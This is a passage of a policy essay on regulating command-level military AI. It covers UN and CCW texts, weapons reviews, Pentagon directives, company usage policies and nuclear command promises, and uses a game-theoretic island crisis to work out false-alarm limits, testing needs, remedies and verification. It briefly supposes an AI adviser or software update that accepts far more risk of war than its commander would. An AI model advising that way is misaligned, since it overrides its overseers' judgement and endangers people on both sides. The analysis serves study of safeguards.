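The figures come from two official United Nations summaries, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported a further First Committee text on autonomous weapons.

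Apart from the nuclear resolution, the resolution on the military domain comes closest to covering command-level AI. Its 2024 version listed miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which he did in a June 2025 report. The 2025 version added three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate who introduced that version said the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

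So most governments have identified the right dangers in writing, but the text doesn't require any state to test for them. Support from the United States, the most important military power, has also weakened. It was not among the two opponents in 2024, but it was among the five in 2025.

At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States, supported a "Blueprint for Action" that also warns of miscalculation and escalation. Erskine and Miller count it as progress because it mentions the United Nations Charter as well as the laws of war. They contrast it with a US-led declaration from 2023, which had 51 signatories and which they read as confined to weapons. Neither document is binding.

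### National reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

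The words "means or method" in Article 36 might cover software that recommends targets, but they are much harder to apply to software that recommends going to war. The article also refers to any applicable rule of international law, which might seem to include the UN Charter's ban on aggression, but a reviewer would learn nothing about a particular weapon by asking whether a state could use it in an illegal war. A state can use almost any weapon that way, even a rifle.

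The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though they can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent.

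The directive requires more evidence than any of the diplomatic texts. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also reduce the chance of "unintended engagements", which the directive defines as harm to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. The tests therefore include an opponent who tries to defeat the weapon, but testers do not have to assess whether the weapon would frighten that opponent into starting a war. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a program that pursued an intruder into a foreign network.

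General laws on AI usually leave out the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells such a system for civilian use, the Act covers that use. According to the Act's preamble, public international law is the more suitable framework for the excluded systems. However, international law's rules on new weapons do not clearly cover advice from AI systems. Russia's resolution on AI, which a General Assembly committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, also expressly excludes military applications, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

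### What the companies allow

Companies that make AI models can also limit how armed forces use them, but Erskine and Miller describe how quickly American companies loosened their limits. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons. Meta kept a ban on military use in its public rules while letting American defence agencies use its Llama models through partner companies.

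The change allowed command-level work in particular. Scale AI advertised a military version of Llama for "planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversary vulnerabilities". Palantir promised that Anthropic's Claude models would help officials "in their decision-making processes". A ban on weapons development, such as the one OpenAI kept, covers neither use.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 followed the same division. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

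Neither exception concerned decisions about war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses the company already supported in his statement on the dispute. The Pentagon could have accepted both exceptions and still used the model to draft the case for an invasion.

A company's rules can matter more than a diplomatic text in one respect, because a company can stop supplying its model. But the customer can then turn to a competitor, so a limit kept by only one of four suppliers may change little beyond which model a headquarters uses.

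### Trying the rules on the island

A simple way to test Erskine and Miller's claim of a regulatory blind spot is to check which rules would apply to the systems in the island crises.

| System | CCW description | Article 36 review | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that attacks any landing force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armed drones that respond to the other side's moves | Yes, if they can choose targets themselves | Yes | Yes, if they can choose targets themselves |
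| Program that decides whether the fleet stays or withdraws | No, unless it also selects targets | Unclear | No, unless it also selects targets |
| Software that predicts whether B will fight | No | Probably not | No |
| Adviser that recommends a show of force | No | Probably not | No |

Rules on weapons cover automated retaliation because it ends in an attack. They do not cover advice from AI, although most of the uses that officials have described in 2026 are advisory.

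Erskine and Miller think regulators associate harm with the weapon that kills, and so overlook software used earlier, when a government forms its view of a threat. Such software also looks harmless because companies sell similar products to civilians.

A device can be covered by the rules without anyone assessing whether it could start a war by mistake. Suppose B's device has a false-alarm rate of 5%. A legal reviewer would worry that it might kill civilian fishermen, and could reject it for that reason. But suppose the device only ever mistakes A's warships on exercise for a landing force. Its errors then kill no civilians, so the reviewer has less to object to, though each error still starts a war in which the two sides together lose 200.

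A lawful and accurate attack can have the same effect. Suppose A is already fighting B and its planning software offers two targets, a supply depot and a radar. Both are military objects with no civilians nearby. Destroying the radar would save A some aircraft, which is worth 2, but B also uses the radar to watch for nuclear attack. The chance that B panics and launches everything it has is 1% after a strike on the depot and 6% after a strike on the radar. The extra five percentage points increase A's expected loss by 5, which is more than the aircraft are worth, and add 10 to the joint risk.

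A lawyer can properly approve either target, because the laws of war protect civilians and limit suffering, and the two options do not differ in either respect. They do differ in what each would lead B to conclude. A commander ought to consider this, but none of the reviews described above requires him to measure how well his software accounts for it.

The rules also assess each state's system separately, although the danger in an exchange between A's and B's drones depends on both. Under the December draft, B would review its drones again if its own engineers changed how the drones select targets, but not if A's engineers changed A's drones, even though that change could be just as dangerous.

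An update can make an AI adviser more dangerous without changing any weapon. A new version of A's software might accept a 20% risk of war where the old one accepted 9%. Even if the software were within the draft's scope, the rule on modifications would not apply, because no target-selection function would have changed.

### Secrecy and the veto

Outsiders could check little of this. The December draft encourages states to share their practices on legal reviews, but this is voluntary and allows for secrecy on national security and commercial grounds. Türkiye told the experts in September that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data. Erskine and Miller expect even more secrecy about decisions to go to war, because governments discuss them in private and regard them as their sovereign right.

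Governments also have strategic reasons to hide the facts. If an inspector asked B whether its device had an override, B would have to consider whether A might read the answer, so the inspector could not treat B's answer as neutral evidence.

Requiring consensus makes stricter rules harder to agree on. In the CCW, any one of 128 parties can prevent an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). At the previous review conference, in 2021, most countries wanted to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, which received little support. Before the 2026 conference, a Human Rights Watch director quoted in the organisation's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*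 (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus.

The island game shows why a state might veto a rule that makes crises safer. In the earlier case, where a landing leads to war 2% of the time and B's device has a false-alarm rate of 5%, banning the device would cut the expected joint war loss from 10 to 4. But it would also lower B's average payoff from 4.5 to −2, because B would lose the island. If the parties decide by consensus, B can block the ban alone, and in general the state that gains most from a dangerous system has the most reason to object.

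Majority voting would not solve the problem by itself. Human Rights Watch points to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW so that no opponent could block them. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it. A treaty on command-level AI without the United States, Russia and China would leave out several of the states most likely to own the systems, though their participation is part of the reason the CCW is slow.

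### The case for existing law and national procedures

Several governments deny that new rules are needed. At a preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegate said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further limits. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own form of human control. His remarks appear in a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

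Türkiye accepted the experts' report only on the understanding that its references to human judgement create no new legal standard, and it does not want the report to become the basis of a treaty. CNews reports that at the Security Council that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and opposed shifting responsibility to international organisations, while China called for limits and close cooperation.

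These governments were discussing weapons or AI in general, but their argument also applies to command-level AI. The Charter forbids aggression whether a person or a computer recommended it, and the December draft states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. These principles are very valuable, since a government that started a war because its software had misread a fishing fleet could not excuse itself by blaming the software.

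It is less useful before the war. B's leaders may sincerely but wrongly believe that they are acting in self-defence. Knowing that they will be responsible for an error gives them a reason to be careful, but no information about how often their warning system is wrong.

One clear advantage of national procedures over any international body is access. The Pentagon can test its software with classified data, watch its officers use it, and find out how much risk of war the software accepts. Foreign inspectors will probably never be allowed to do this, so the defenders of national procedures are right that most assessment will have to happen inside governments.

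Governments have some incentive to review these devices thoroughly, because they do not want an accidental war, but they may not do so. Even a careful national review could confirm every number for the device with a 5% false-alarm rate and still approve it, because B gains from it and nobody asked the reviewers to count A's losses.

Some of the weapon rules would help in a crisis even though they were written for other purposes. One example is the December draft's limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. If an officer had to approve any response after the third round of the drones' exchange, the responses would grow to only 1.6 times their initial strength before an officer reviewed them, instead of more than six times. But the limit applies only to attacks, so the drones could still threaten each other with radar locks and close passes any number of times.

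It is uncertain how much of this will survive. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had fundamentally changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The next two years of talks could weaken the text further.

Erskine and Miller concede that their expectation about AI in decisions to go to war is still speculative. A government could reasonably argue that it is too early to write detailed rules for systems whose use no outsider has observed. That is a fair argument against a detailed treaty now, but a weaker one against asking a ministry to test the planning software it already uses.

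### Where nuclear rules already reach command

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Governments have made statements about the decision to use them, and in some cases about the information that leads to that decision.

| Statement | Who made it | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
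| Paper for a nuclear treaty conference, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 states | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly text, 2025 | 118 states in favour | The command, control and communications systems |

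The word "informing" is important because a president could make the decision himself, as promised, while seeing only what one AI model shows him. A promise about informing the decision should also cover the officer who checks a warning before it reaches the president. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), a human "in the loop" has traditionally verified and analysed what the warning and command systems report, as well as ordering any launch.

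Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House in 2021 and proposed the American promise, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found the proposal odd and let it into the review partly because they had more pressing concerns. His account supports the case for national procedures, since the most detailed promise on command-level AI began inside one government. It also shows that the promise rested on little assessment. The Arms Control Association objects that the nuclear powers have not explained in detail how they would put such wording into practice.

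McGuire does not read it as a ban on AI in nuclear command. He expects AI to be very useful in early warning and wants the limit to apply to the decision to use the weapons. On that reading, a model can process all the information the president relies on, as long as people take part at each critical step. The protection this gives depends on what those people can see besides the model's output. The American requirement for two independent sensors helps more here, because it concerns the evidence and not just whether a person is present.

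The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was shorter and covered less. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considers a success by the standards of US-Chinese arms control. Checking whether either side keeps its word would require knowing how its military uses AI, which both governments keep secret. India's delegate made a similar statement in October 2026, saying that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

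In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and further dialogue with China, Axios reported. Such a channel would let one side quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident, though the other might not believe it.

In 2025 the General Assembly voted on a demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had promised human control three years earlier, but they voted against the text, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and three others. It is unclear why. The three may have objected to its scope, since it covers whole systems and not only decisions, or to its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. They may also dislike having others demand what they have offered voluntarily. The vote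 shows that a state may promise a limit voluntarily and still reject the same limit when others demand it.

All these statements apply only to a state's own nuclear weapons, but nuclear and conventional operations may not stay separate in a real crisis. The Arms Control Association notes that armed forces run the two partly through the same networks, and that the Pentagon plans to connect them further where appropriate. It warns that planning software for a conventional war could give too little weight to escalation and recommend strikes on the enemy's nuclear command facilities. The radar in the earlier example is a target of this kind. A's decision to bomb it is conventional, so A can follow its software's advice without breaking any promise about nuclear weapons. B's president then has to decide whether a nuclear attack is coming, with one fewer radar to check the warning.

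## How a regulator could assess a command-level system

To find out whether a command-level system makes a crisis more dangerous, a regulator has to count both sides' losses, not only those of the state that owns the system. No government or international body has adopted a standard procedure for this. The steps below combine the island calculations with the principles of risk analysis in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study of how US agencies assess the risk of nuclear war.

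1. List every decision the system influences, including those it only informs.
2. Write the crisis as a game twice, once with the system and once without it.
3. Find the parameter values at which the verdict changes.
4. Gather evidence on each of those parameters.
5. Play the system against varied opponents, including copies of itself.
6. Calculate the joint risk over the whole range of values that the evidence allows.
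7. Choose a remedy and run the analysis again with the remedy in place.
8. Set the events that will trigger a reassessment.

The committee also wants analysts to start from the decision they are supposed to inform, trace how one event depends on another, and let independent reviewers inspect their assumptions.

The list made in the first step should include software that merges data from many sources, which is easy to leave out because it recommends nothing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that such software may give leaders false confidence in what they see.

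Automated retaliation is a good example to work through because it has fewer decisions to list and fewer parameters to estimate than an advisory system. The same steps apply to both. Regulators may encounter other systems more often than automated retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine, and that the danger lies in arms racing, miscalculation and speed.

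### Where the verdict changes

B plans to install the device that attacks any landing force. The device affects B's decision to fight, A's decision to land, and probably B's willingness to compromise beforehand. As in the earlier example, without the device, a landing leads to war 2% of the time (*w*) even though B wants to yield. Testers estimate the device's false-alarm rate (*e*) at between 0.1% and 5%.

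Without the device, B's average payoff is −2 and the expected joint loss from war is 4. With it, B's average payoff falls from 9.9 to 4.5 as the false-alarm rate rises, so B is better off with the device across the whole range. The expected joint loss rises from 0.2 to 10 over the same range, and it passes the no-device level of 4 when the false-alarm rate reaches 2%.

A regulator who works only for B could stop here, because B's limit is 10.9% and no result within the testers' range would change the verdict. A regulator who counts both sides needs to know whether the rate is above or below 2%, which the current estimate doesn't settle.

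### How much testing is enough

If a device has a false-alarm rate of *r*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a false alarm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers need enough trials, all without a false alarm, to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Claim about the false-alarm rate | Trials needed without a single false alarm |
|---|---|
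| Below 10.9% (B's own limit) | 26 |
| Below 2% (the joint limit) | 149 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

B can satisfy itself with 26 trials, but the joint verdict requires 149. B's engineers would need about 3,000 trials to support the most optimistic estimate of 0.1%.

Each trial has to be a whole simulated crisis, because the false-alarm rate is a probability per crisis. The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios and run each one ten times, and the software never raises a false alarm but responds the same way whenever a scenario is repeated. Only 30 of the 300 results are independent, so they can show only that the rate is below about 9.5%. B's ministry could still approve the device on that evidence.

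A strict test also rejects good devices. A device with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would halve the risk of war, but it has a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 149 trials and so failing. Testers can allow one false alarm if they run 236 trials, but this device would still fail about two times in three. Regulators who want to approve it need either many more trials or a lower standard of confidence.

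The other half of the comparison, *w*, is harder to test, because no simulator can show how often a frightened garrison would open fire. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), expert judgement is often all that analysts have for such questions, and they need to watch for the experts' biases. In *Reflections*, Scouras compares four sources of evidence on the likelihood that nuclear deterrence fails: historical cases, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory. He concludes that none of them is sufficient by itself.

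Suppose the experts can say only that *w* is between 0.5% and 4%. A device with a false-alarm rate below 0.5% then passes wherever in that range *w* lies, and one with a rate above 4% fails. If the rate is between those figures, the regulator should report that it cannot reach a verdict.

Armed forces already measure parts of their command systems. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and carry it out in time. For one radio link to the missile silos, 99% connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

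These figures measure how reliably the forces would launch when ordered, but a regulator worried about accidental war needs to know how often they would launch when nobody intended it. Hayes adds that the instruction has no measures suited to AI, such as false-positive rates or performance against hostile inputs, though the command may have revised it since. He also recalls an argument by Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, that no single probability could describe communications during an attack, because the attack would keep changing which ones worked. Trials of B's device should therefore include crises in which some radars and links have already failed.

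### Opponents who land anyway

The 2% limit assumes that the device always deters A. But A may not have heard of the device or may not believe in it, or one of A's officers may land without orders. If A lands anyway with probability *x*, and the device never misses a landing, the chance of war is

*x* + (1 − *x*)*e*.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this passes 2% when *x* is about 1.9%. An almost perfect device therefore makes the crisis more dangerous if A ignores it more than about once in 53 crises. Lowering the false-alarm rate further would not affect this risk.

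The device can also be played against a copy of itself, as if A had bought the same one to protect its own coast. A false alarm on either side would then start a war, so if the errors are independent, the chance of war is 1 − (1 − *e*)². This lowers the joint limit on each device's false-alarm rate from 2% to about 1%. The following table uses a rate of 1%, which was well below the earlier limit.

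| Situation | Chance of war | Expected joint loss from war |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 2% | 4 |
| Device, and A always stays at home | 1% | 2 |
| Device, and A has an identical one | 2% | 4 |
| Device, and A lands anyway in 2% of crises | 3% | 6 |

The regulator should also test the system against opponents who attack its sensors. A third country that wants A and B to fight might feed false signals to B's device, even though A does not want to set it off.

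### Invented payoffs and irrational leaders

One objection is that the payoffs are made up. Nobody knows whether each side would lose ten times the island's value in a war.

This does not affect the joint verdict. If each side would lose *L* in a war, the expected joint loss is 2*Le* with the device and 2*Lw* without it. As long as A is deterred, the device lowers the risk whenever *e* is below *w*, whatever the value of *L*, so the regulator needs only to compare these two probabilities. This fits the National Academies' 2023 finding that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones.

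The claim that B always gains is less secure. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, B gains only if its loss from war is less than about 32 times the value of the island. As B's loss from war grows, its limit approaches the joint limit. A state's own interests are therefore a fairly good guide to the joint risk when war would ruin it, but a bad guide when it could survive a terrible war.

A game may predict A's choices badly if A is irrational, but a regulator can still use it to work out how irrational A would have to be for the verdict to change. In this example, A would have to land despite near-certain war in about 2% of crises. Officials who have studied A's leaders may be unable to predict their choices, but they can probably judge whether 2% is too high or too low.

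In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) objects to the whole approach. She argues that game theory reduced reason to following rules, which a machine can do without understanding the problem it is solving. In her account, the theory developed around military problems and suits antagonism. She also argues that it makes preparing to fight a nuclear war look rational, since a threat is credible only if a state seems ready to carry it out. She notes that even the staff of RAND, who had done much to develop the theory, were disenchanted with it by the 1960s because it had not produced a science of warfare.

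Much of Amadae's criticism is fair. B's payoffs make it rational to accept a one-in-twelve chance of catastrophe for the sake of an island. The decision to count A's losses comes from outside the game. It is a moral and political choice, and a regulator should present it as one instead of hiding it in a formula. The criticism is strongest against analysts who treat an equilibrium as advice, and has less force against using a game to find out which facts a decision depends on.

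Calculating thresholds also won't show a regulator that the game itself is wrong. A device with a 1% false-alarm rate halves the risk in each crisis, but if owning it makes B bolder, so that B gets into twice as many crises, the risk per year stays the same. A calculation for a single crisis would not show this. Shanahan wrote for the Arms Control Association that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he called exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. As a partial safeguard, the regulator could have two teams write the game separately. If they reach different verdicts, the regulator learns which assumption to investigate.

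### What each remedy changes

Remedies are easier to compare if the regulator identifies the parameter each one changes. The last column of this table is based on an assumed false-alarm rate of 5% for the device. The joint loss is then 10, compared with 4 without the device.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it would take to bring the joint loss down to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | Removes the device, after which A may land again | The ban itself |
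| Tested human control | Share of false alarms that operators stop | 60% stopped |
| Quantitative safety limit | Highest false-alarm rate allowed | A limit of 2% |
| Delay before firing | Time in which people can stop a false alarm | Enough time to stop 60% |
| Hotline | Share of false alarms that the governments contain before they become a war | 60% contained |
| Notification | Chance that A lands without knowing about the device | Cannot do it alone, because the false alarms remain |

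NTI's *Assessing and managing the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* describes automated retaliatory launch as highly risky and says that states should avoid it. In the simple game, a ban is the right remedy at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but at 0.1% it would raise the joint loss from 0.2 to 4. The case for a ban therefore depends mostly on evidence. To avoid a ban, B would have to show that its false alarms and A's undeterred landings together lead to war in less than 2% of crises. B can test its own software in 3,000 simulations, but it cannot simulate A's government. Where a war would be nuclear, a ban seems the better default.

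Two weak remedies can reduce the risk of war more than either would alone. If operators stop 40% of false alarms and a hotline contains 40% of the rest, the chance of war falls from 5% to 1.8%. Either remedy alone would leave it at 3%. The 1.8% figure assumes that the two fail independently. If both fail whenever a crisis moves too fast for anyone to talk, the second adds nothing.

A delay helps mainly by giving the operators more time to stop false alarms. If a few more minutes raise the share they stop from 30% to 60%, the chance of war falls from 3.5% to 2%. But if those minutes also let A secure the island before the device fires, the device no longer deters A, so B has no reason to accept the delay.

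### Turning human control into a test

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but disagreement about how. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn this principle into operational safeguards. The same problem arises in US policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum of 5 June to make its advanced AI "reliable, steerable, controllable, and accountable" and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A tester can't check whether a system is "controllable" until someone specifies what a person must be able to stop, how often, and in how much time.

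For B's device, a regulator could require operators to stop at least 60% of false alarms within the time a real crisis would allow. Checking this takes much less testing than measuring the false-alarm rate, because testers can plant false alarms instead of waiting for them. If operators stop 75 of 100 planted alarms, testers can be 95% confident that the true share is at least about two-thirds. Stopping that share would cut a false-alarm rate of 5% to less than 1.7%.

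The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends testing people in conditions close to real use, such as when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. The people being tested also shouldn't know which alarms are planted, and some scenarios should simulate real attacks.

Operators who sometimes cancel a justified response weaken deterrence only a little. With the island's payoffs, A will still not land unless it expects them to cancel at least nine times in ten. This holds only if the operators are allowed to judge whether the landing is real, but not whether the island is worth a war.

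### Limits borrowed from nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators once relied on lists of required safety features, without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes how this changed. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used event trees, diagrams that follow a fault through each safeguard that might stop it and give each branch a probability. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research on the method. By 1986 it had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

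The commission illustrates such rules with a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but can be opened by either a rip-cord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want the same approach for nuclear command. States could agree, for instance, to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year, and each could meet the limit with its own technology. Saltini and Pan think a promise to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because it guarantees nothing about the risk.

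Their example of an event tree begins with an AI system that reports a threat that doesn't exist. The rates used here are invented for illustration. If this happens once a year, other systems fail to correct one such report in 100, operators miss one in ten of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the reports that reach them, the chance of an accidental launch is one in 100,000 per year. That is 100 times the proposed limit. If the operators see only the same model's output and catch nothing, the chance rises to one in 10,000 per year.

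Confirming an accident rate of one in 10 million per year by watching the whole system would take about 30 million accident-free years, so analysts have to test each branch and multiply the results. They can check a one-in-100 branch with about 300 trials, but testing the branches separately doesn't show whether the safeguards would fail together.

Unlike a reactor, an opponent also adapts to the safety rules. An event tree can include an adversary who fakes an attack, but it cannot easily represent one who becomes bolder because B's system is now slower to fire. It also misses an adviser that reports every fact correctly but accepts twice the risk its commander would. Reactor-style safety limits are useful for accidents and should be part of the game, where they set the false-alarm rate.

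Saltini and Pan admit that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, and that states may find the risks impossible to quantify. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little current promises guarantee. Hayes, by contrast, argues that precise reliability figures may give leaders an illusion of control and make them more willing to use nuclear weapons. A regulator can reduce that danger by publishing ranges instead of single figures, but a president who is told that a system passed may not ask about the range.

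### Notification and hotlines

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and contact instead of limits on weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. States would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. In the island example, sharing this information would lower the chance that A lands because it does not know about B's device.

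The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further and calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. It also recommends that nuclear states give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. That would give operators more time to catch a false alarm.

Hotlines may work less well for AI accidents than for human ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments usually resolve a misunderstanding by agreeing on what happened. If B cannot explain why its device fired, or promise that it won't fire again, a call gives A little reason to hold back. Before counting on a hotline to contain 60% of false alarms, a regulator should test it in joint exercises where one side has to explain a software failure it does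 not understand.

### When to assess again

A software update may change how the system behaves, so trials of the old version no longer count in full as evidence. If B updated its device every 30 days, it would need to complete about five crisis trials a day to show again each month that the rate was below 2%. Software can do that in simulation, but human crews probably can't. The regulator could therefore require a full reassessment only when an update changes how the system detects, interprets or responds to an attack, and a smaller set of trials for other updates.

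Strategic Command's instruction is a precedent because it requires large initial tests of a weapon system and annual tests to detect any decline. The services must also report changes in command procedures and how these affect the mission. Hayes could not tell from the released text how often the services must retest everything after a major change in communications.

For command-level AI, some events that should reopen the case happen outside the state that owns the system. If A installs a similar device, the joint limit halves even though nothing in B has changed. A single actual false alarm should also reopen the case. After 149 clean trials, B could claim a rate below 2%. If the next trial produces a false alarm, B can claim only a rate below about 3.1% with the same confidence.

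### When a state would keep its promise

Suppose B signs an agreement not to install the device. Let *g* be its gain from cheating undetected, *F* the penalty if caught, measured as how much worse off B is than if it had complied, and *p* the chance of detection. Cheating brings B an average of (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* more than complying does. B therefore complies if

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* ≤ 0, that is, if *p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

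With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the device raises B's payoff from −2 to 4.5, so *g* is 6.5. If the penalty is 20, inspectors need at least a 25% chance of catching B to deter cheating. A better device makes cheating more tempting. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, *g* rises to 11.9 and inspectors need at least a 37% chance of catching B.

Inspectors need a higher chance of detecting violations if they also make mistaken accusations. If they wrongly accuse a compliant B with probability *f*, B loses an average of *fF* even when it complies, and the required chance of detection rises to (*g* + *fF*)/(*g* + *F*). With *f* at 10%, B complies with the ban on the less reliable device only if the chance of detection is at least 32%.

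The formula also assumes that B loses its gain when caught. If B keeps the island and suffers a penalty *C* instead, it complies only if *p* is at least *g*/*C*, and no inspection is good enough when *C* is smaller than *g*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this difficulty in a larger case, a US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The penalty for breaking the promise has to exceed the gain that even an aggressive government would expect from doing so, and damage to a country's reputation may be far too small. They add that a government's intentions can change after it makes the promise.

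Software is hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured the neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. If inspectors had only a 5% chance of proving that B has the device, the penalty would have to be at least 123.5, more than B would lose in a war.

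An automatic device deters A only if A suspects that it exists, which ought to help inspectors. But A will stay at home even if it thinks the probability that the device exists is only about 10%, while other states would presumably want much stronger proof before punishing B, so B can cheat by letting rumours spread.

This suggests making agreements about physical things, such as a launcher that cannot fire until someone connects a cable. Fujimoto and Benz propose research on monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. Computing power can at least be measured, but a crude device with a high false-alarm rate might need very little of it. Agreements also work where *g* is small. A government gains almost nothing by secretly disconnecting a hotline, so it will probably keep a promise to maintain one without inspection.

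### Who could do the work

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal assigns the work in the United States to government bodies. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the agency that maintains nuclear warheads and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. These bodies have the necessary access. Militaries also want their systems to work, as Horowitz points out, which is a reason to expect these bodies to look hard for malfunctions.

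But Strategic Command would be assessing systems that it uses, with B's limit of 10.9% in mind instead of the joint limit of 2%. Reactor owners also run many of their own tests, but a separate commission sets the limit. Command procedures have no such commission, and under the instruction Hayes obtained, each armed service chooses its own method for measuring them, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and can ask for a waiver if it cannot run enough weapon tests.

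Independent review is possible even when a system is secret. The National Academies' committee heard evidence in classified meetings over seven months and published an unclassified version of its report. A similar panel, answering to a legislature, could check the ministry's trials, write its own version of the game and calculate the joint risk. The legislature would have to tell the panel to count foreign losses, because a ministry is unlikely to count them voluntarily.

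An international body could do less than a national regulator, but it could maintain the assessment method and a shared set of test crises. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats regulation as a game in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's best response. A national regulator can move first by setting limits before a ministry buys anything, but an international body usually can't, because the states it wants to regulate must first agree to its rules.

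The panel could publish its method, the method's limits and whether a system passed, while keeping the scenarios and exact rates secret. A should discount a pass, since B would like A to believe that B's device exists and works. A failure is more believable because it embarrasses B, although B could later use the failure as an excuse for an attack B had ordered.
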